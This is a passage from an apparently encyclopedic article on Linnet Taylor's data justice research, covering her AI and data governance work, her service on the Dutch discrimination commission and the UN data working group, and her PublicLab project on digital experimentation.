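The article shows that most of these bodies lacked the power to stop anything. It is less convincing about timing and motive, because Taylor and Dencik chose their examples and did not count how many ethics initiatives followed a scandal. They also suggest that MIT's *Moral Machine*, an online survey about whom a driverless car should hit, was partly a political move to make such cars seem inevitable. Their evidence is that its designer hoped to help regulators plan rules the public would accept, but that hope is also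 compatible with an ordinary interest in public opinion.

They write that without attention to politics, much of data ethics amounts to "selecting new wallpaper for a building that is on fire". They argue that ethical reflection has to come before a decision and be able to change it, and that regulation should make companies trustworthy. Christiane Woopen, who chaired Germany's Data Ethics Commission, saw less tension between ethics and law and described ethics as the basis on which a democracy sets its rules.

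### The Cardiff project

Dencik led a separate ERC project at Cardiff that is easy to confuse with Taylor's, because both won Starting Grants in the 2017 round and both had the acronym DATAJUSTICE. The Cardiff project received €1,383,920 and was due to run from January 2018 to December 2022, according to the website Opendata, web and dolomites. Its last reporting period ended in December 2023.

Taylor looked for principles that people in different parts of the world could agree on, while Dencik's team worked in Europe and started from inequality in particular institutions. CORDIS's *Data Justice* lists fieldwork on asylum in Britain and Greece, on policing in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands, and on the workplace in Britain, Greece and the Netherlands.

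The treatment of asylum seekers illustrates the difference. Taylor objects when people must give their biometrics to a private company to register for asylum, because they have no real choice about the technology. The Cardiff researchers studied fingerprinting as part of the asylum system, including the system's history and political aims. They found that people's experience of injustice was often connected to this wider setting, and that public debate focused on privacy and biased algorithms and neglected social and economic rights. *Data justice* (Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero, 2022) likewise presents the concept as a move beyond digital rights. Taylor's framework stays closer to rights, which makes it easier to turn into rules but less useful for criticising an unjust policy that handles data correctly.

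### Criticism and replies

*Advancing data justice research and practice interim report* criticises early data justice research for relying mainly on Anglo-European academic ideas, both in the problems it addressed and in the remedies it considered. A related review, *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), describes the later literature as more global and intercultural.

Taylor had made a similar complaint about critical data studies in 2015, and she tried to avoid the problem in her own project. AoIR's *Jobs*, a recruitment notice for the project, said she particularly hoped to find candidates from developing countries or activist networks. The team worked in Kenya and Singapore, and the COVID-19 book had contributors from many countries. But Taylor chose the three pillars before the fieldwork began, and the project's final report does not explain how the fieldwork changed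 them. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to the framework than to the research that followed.

The framework may also be too abstract to guide law, since the Aadhaar judges could have used the same pillar to defend opposite conclusions. Transformative Private Law, a legal blog, places more of the blame on lawyers, who have written very little about justice in EU data law. It cites Taylor's work as one possible source of ideas, but takes its own theory of justice from the philosopher Rainer Forst and applies it to specific legal tools. For instance, large companies can use contracts and intellectual property rights to decide who gets access to data, and smaller firms and consumers have little say in the terms.

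Taylor defended abstract work in the 2019 interview. She said lawmakers and activists were already at work but had not agreed whether they wanted to promote an efficient market, protect people from it, or stop some data from flowing at all. She also doubted that data protection law was enough. Many countries were copying the European version without the means to enforce it, and she thought most policy attention went to its role in helping markets work. The four benchmarks of 2022 are more practical, though a legislator would still have to decide what to do when, for example, inclusiveness conflicts with the protection of public goods.

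In *What role can governance play in data justice* (2025), Dencik calls the benchmarks ambitious and considered, but questions how they can work while powerful interests are openly consolidating around AI. Taylor's team replied in *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people* (2025), which considers whether competition over AI has made data governance obsolete. In the title, the team concedes part of Dencik's point, since rules about data cannot by themselves limit the power of the companies that hold it.

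## Professorship, public roles and the move to Erasmus University, 2021 to 2026

Taylor became Professor of International Data Governance on 1 October 2021, when the Global Data Justice project had seventeen months left to run. Tilburg University gave the chair more practical questions than the project had started with, including when to draw "red lines" for technologies such as biometrics and automated decision-making, how to take account of marginalised people's concerns, and how to turn high-level principles into concrete arrangements. Taylor said she wanted to find out how people's basic values become, or fail to become, rights and norms in different parts of the world, and how far the differences could or should be reconciled. The Luminate foundation and the EU AI Fund also supported her work at the time.

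### The inaugural address

Taylor's inaugural lecture as professor, on 12 May 2023, was titled "'Doe eens gewoon': politics, community and the academy" (the Dutch means roughly "just act normal"). According to Tilburg University's announcement, she would ask why people accuse academics of activism and expect them to stay out of the political implications of their own work.

Her explanation was that research on important issues brings different ways of producing knowledge into conflict. Some disciplines aim for objectivity, while others try to understand subjective experience, and she holds that both rest on scientific method. In technology governance, the conflict becomes a dispute about expertise, since lawmakers who want to know how an AI system affects people can listen to the technologists who built it or to the people who live with it. Taylor defended research that goes "against the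 grain" on subjects like gender and discrimination, and argued that positive engagement with politics can strengthen academic communities.

This is a good answer to the charge that such research is unscientific, but a weaker one to critics who accept the methods and suspect that scholars' politics decide which questions they ask. People also cannot draw on lived experience to describe a system they do not know about, as Taylor's work on group privacy had shown.

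Taylor had some experience of working across this divide. By 2023 she sat on the steering committee of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. She also contributed to *A Canon Is a Blunt Force Instrument*, a chapter by de Groot, Fletcher and colleagues. Its six contributors teach and research data at three Dutch universities. They share workplaces, and in the chapter they ask whether they understand one another when they talk about "data".

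### Governing AI through data

Taylor's main recent statement on AI is *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data*, a 2025 article written with Siddharth de Souza, Aaron Martin and Joan López Solano. Its premise is that AI depends on collecting and analysing data, so controlling data is also a way to control AI.

Taylor and colleagues first review three ideas behind existing policy. The first, the market-based approach, treats data mainly as something to trade. The second separates personal from non-personal data and gives people rights only over the personal kind. The third, strategic sovereignty, treats data as a resource that a state or bloc should control in its own interest. Taylor's earlier work had shown a weakness in the second approach, because phone records with the names removed can still expose a whole village.

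The article then tests six practical models against the team's four benchmarks. One is personal data sovereignty, in which individuals control their own data. This model could help a person contest a use of their data, but it might fall short of the benchmarks because it would not by itself build any public infrastructure and would do little for someone whom a company classifies using other people's data.

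The paper argues that many of these systems are unexplainable by design, "for political reasons", and that contestability "is a question of power, not design". If this is right, a clear explanation of an automated decision is of little use to a person who has nobody to appeal to. The remark about unexplainable systems fits a welfare algorithm that an agency keeps secret better than it fits large language models, because even their developers struggle to explain how the models reach an answer.

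The article drew several published commentaries. Hintz (2025), in *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance*, supports the benchmarks but wants more on how affected people would take part in decisions, from the use of a single system to national policy. Hintz and colleagues at Cardiff University had studied citizen juries and similar exercises in Britain. They found that people without expertise could discuss AI in enough depth to make recommendations, some of which directly affected policy. But the organisers had considerable room to steer the discussion, for instance towards accepting a use of data, and citizens usually gained no power to decide.

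Dencik disagreed most strongly, arguing that the drive for unfettered AI development has sidelined governance itself, especially proposals for public control and for ways to refuse a technology. In her view, benchmarks are meaningful only if they account for these politics and connect to political mobilisation around data justice. In their reply, Taylor and colleagues consider what arguments remain for contesting the "capture" of data governance.

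Dencik is asking who would have the power to apply a benchmark, so a better one would not answer her objection. The British evidence partly supports her, since even organisers who invited citizens to take part seldom let them make the decisions. Still, benchmarks can be useful without a willing government, because campaigners who oppose a law need to explain what is wrong with it and what they would accept instead.

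### The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism

Hintz illustrates the politics behind AI with its use to detect benefit fraud rather than tax evasion. The Netherlands had already had a national scandal of this kind, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. After that scandal and the Black Lives Matter protests, the lower house of parliament ordered an inquiry into discrimination, according to the Dutch senate's account of a later meeting (Eerste Kamer, *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme*, 2026).

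The inquiry's Dutch name is the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme (2026). Its members had to study discrimination and racism in the country, examine all of government for discrimination and ethnic profiling, and advise on how to improve policy and law. They began in 2022. Taylor joined on 1 April 2024 and left on 25 April 2026, according to her profile at Tilburg University.

She therefore left twelve days before the Commission published its report on data-driven profiling and about six weeks before its final report. She was a member during much of the work, and profiling is close to her own subject. But both reports are collective, so her membership does not show which findings or recommendations she proposed, drafted or opposed.

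The profiling report, *Principes voor profilering* ("Principles for profiling"), appeared on 7 May 2026. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme defines data-driven profiling as selecting and categorising citizens or groups of citizens by shared characteristics or behaviour derived from data. Dutch public bodies increasingly use it for "risk-based" supervision, checking people in advance because their group supposedly has a higher risk of fraud or crime.

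Such checks can seem justified by their own results. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 benefit claimants, 2 per cent of whom commit fraud. If officials check 1,000 claimants in the first neighbourhood and 100 in the second, they will find about 20 cases in the first and two in the second. Anyone who compares only the number of cases will conclude that the first neighbourhood is ten times worse, and may send even more inspectors there. Officials have to divide the cases by the number of checks to see that the rate is the same in both.

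The final report, *Discriminatie doorbreken* ("Breaking through discrimination"), followed on 8 June. The Commission found that discrimination remained widespread in Dutch society and within government, where it was embedded in "laws, rules, systems and working methods", according to NL Times' *State commission* (2026). It also concluded that the government had not done enough to carry out earlier recommendations. Its ten new recommendations include discrimination assessments across the whole public sector, stronger anti-discrimination law, a government that better reflects the population's diversity, and an end to the profiling of citizens.

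Ending profiling would be a red line of the kind Taylor's chair was meant to study. It is also a more drastic demand than the title of the May report suggests, because principles for profiling imply that the practice will continue. How drastic the demand is depends on whether the ban would cover every risk model or only those that select people by group characteristics.

Two members of the lower house reacted on 10 June. Beckerman (2026) proposed in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* that the government carry out the recommendations on profiling, because existing limits often gave too little protection in practice. Schilder (2026) questioned the minister in *Vragen van het lid Schilder* about the Commission's call for politicians and the media to speak up more when they hear discriminatory remarks. The minister put off responding to the profiling report until the government answered the final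 report, according to a letter published by Officiële bekendmakingen (2026), the government's official publications service.

When former members of the Commission met a senate committee on 29 September, the senators mainly wanted to know what had happened to the recommendations. Mirko Noordegraaf, the former vice-chair, told them that the discrimination assessment worked, because public bodies changed their policies and procedures after completing one. He thought it should be somewhat more compulsory.

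### The UN working group

Taylor's other public role concerned data governance between countries. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to form a working group on data. The group has 27 state and 27 non-state members, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Taylor was one of the non-state members, alongside people from Microsoft, the online retailer Zalando and the Internet Society, according to UNCTAD's *List of participants* (2025).

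The group's tasks included proposing ways to make national, regional and international data systems work together, share the benefits of data, and move data safely across borders, as described in IISD's *Working Group on Data Governance at All Levels Established*. Its members were to contribute to a progress report for the General Assembly's 2026 session, according to IT for Change's *First Meeting of the UN CSTD Multi-Stakeholder Working Group on Data Governance*.

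At the first meeting, in May 2025, members discussed what the report should contain. Alejandro Saucedo of Zalando listed six technical foundations, including a shared taxonomy, a way to trace where data come from, and human oversight. According to UNCTAD's record, Taylor then proposed a chapter on "Public Interest Data", which would examine who owns data and how data produce value. Her proposal would have brought the distribution of power into a discussion that could easily have stayed technical. It also matches the benchmark on public goods in the article she published that January.

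The group divided its work into tracks and adopted a "modified consensus". Members who disagreed could have their views set out in the main text rather than in an annex, without blocking everyone else, according to Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series*. This probably made it easier to keep a proposal like Taylor's in the report, but harder to commit governments to it.

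The fifth meeting, in March 2026, was still mainly about the report's structure and content, according to Digital Watch's *Fifth meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*. Taylor's membership ended on 10 September. It is unclear whether the final text includes the chapter she proposed.

### Experiments on the public

Taylor's newest research is on digital experimentation, which means testing products, policies or hypotheses on people through digital systems, often without their knowledge. It began with living labs, parts of a city where companies, researchers and officials try out new technology in everyday conditions. One living lab, the Eindhoven nightlife project, used light and scent to influence crowds.

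In *Exploitation as innovation*, Taylor (2021) argues that data technologies were turning living labs, which were supposed to be collaborations between citizens and researchers, into tests of how companies can influence the public. One of her two reasons for applying the rules of research ethics to the labs is that they had begun "to test people using technology", whereas a lab would normally test technology using people. For example, a city tests technology when it installs new street lamps to see whether they save electricity, but it tests people when it changes the lamps' colour to see whether drinkers become calmer.

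Her second reason is that these experiments aim to discover how to influence people outside the lab. Even if everyone on the street agreed to take part, they could not consent for people elsewhere on whom a company might later use the results.

Taylor widened the argument on 30 May 2023 in a lecture that opened her fellowship in Amsterdam. The University of Amsterdam's announcement, *Whose guinea-pig are you?*, traces modern research ethics to codes written after the Second World War on the model of medical research. A medical trial has clear boundaries and goals set in advance, and its researchers answer to a profession. An ethics committee can therefore read the plan, weigh the risks and check that participants will give informed consent, all before the trial starts.

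A committee has no such moment when companies and governments test continuously, because they may change the question as results come in and may never stop testing. Some of this testing is fairly visible, as in living labs or asylum procedures. People are less likely to notice it in welfare programmes, humanitarian aid or the use of behavioural economics by businesses and policymakers.

Facebook's emotion experiment shows how a study can escape ethics review even when academics take part. For a week in 2012, Facebook showed more than 600,000 users fewer positive or fewer negative posts to find out whether the mood of their own posts would change. It did, though only very slightly. Facebook treated its general terms of use as consent. Cornell University, where some of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics procedures did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment itself for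 internal purposes. A university team planning the same experiment alone would have needed ethical approval.

In PublicLab, Taylor proposes to give people in mass digital experiments as much protection as participants in traditional ones. The European Research Council awarded the project a Consolidator Grant of €2 million, a type of grant for researchers who are already some years into an independent career. CORDIS lists three aims:

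- to clarify when digital experimentation becomes problematic, and gather evidence on emerging risks
- to study how different kinds of organisation combine across borders to test policies, products or hypotheses
- to produce a conceptual framework for governing such experiments, especially where responsibility is divided between public and private bodies

The project's examples show why it needs a clearer definition of "experiment". Alongside the Facebook study, CORDIS lists the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the testing of AI psychology chatbots on vulnerable users. Facebook compared groups of users in a controlled experiment, whereas Cambridge Analytica is better known for taking people's data and using it in political campaigns, which was objectionable whether or not anyone was running an experiment. If "experiment" covers both, it may come to mean any harmful use of data.

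A narrow definition also has problems. Websites constantly compare two versions of a page to see which works better, and asking for consent each time would be impractical. A company could also avoid the rules by imposing an untested change on everybody, which might do more harm, and the company would learn less from it. Taylor's distinction between testing technology and testing people helps with the simplest cases, but it helps less with a chatbot for people in distress, where the developer learns about the product and its users at the same time.

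### The chair in Global Digital Politics

Erasmus University's executive board appointed Taylor to a chair in Global Digital Politics at the International Institute of Social Studies (ISS), to start in September 2026. ISS, in The Hague, specialises in development studies, the field she trained in. According to ISS, she would focus on PublicLab, with a doctoral researcher and postdocs recruited from around the world. ISS linked the appointment to disputes over who owns data and to the weaker legal protection people often have in the Global South.

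It is not certain that the move went ahead on schedule. In late October 2026, Taylor's Tilburg University profile still listed her professorship there without an end date. She may have kept a position there, or the university may not have updated the page. It is also uncertain which university hosts the PublicLab grant. CORDIS named Tilburg as the host in June, before Taylor was due to leave. However, researchers can take ERC grants to a new university, and the plan to build the PublicLab team at ISS suggests that Taylor intended to.
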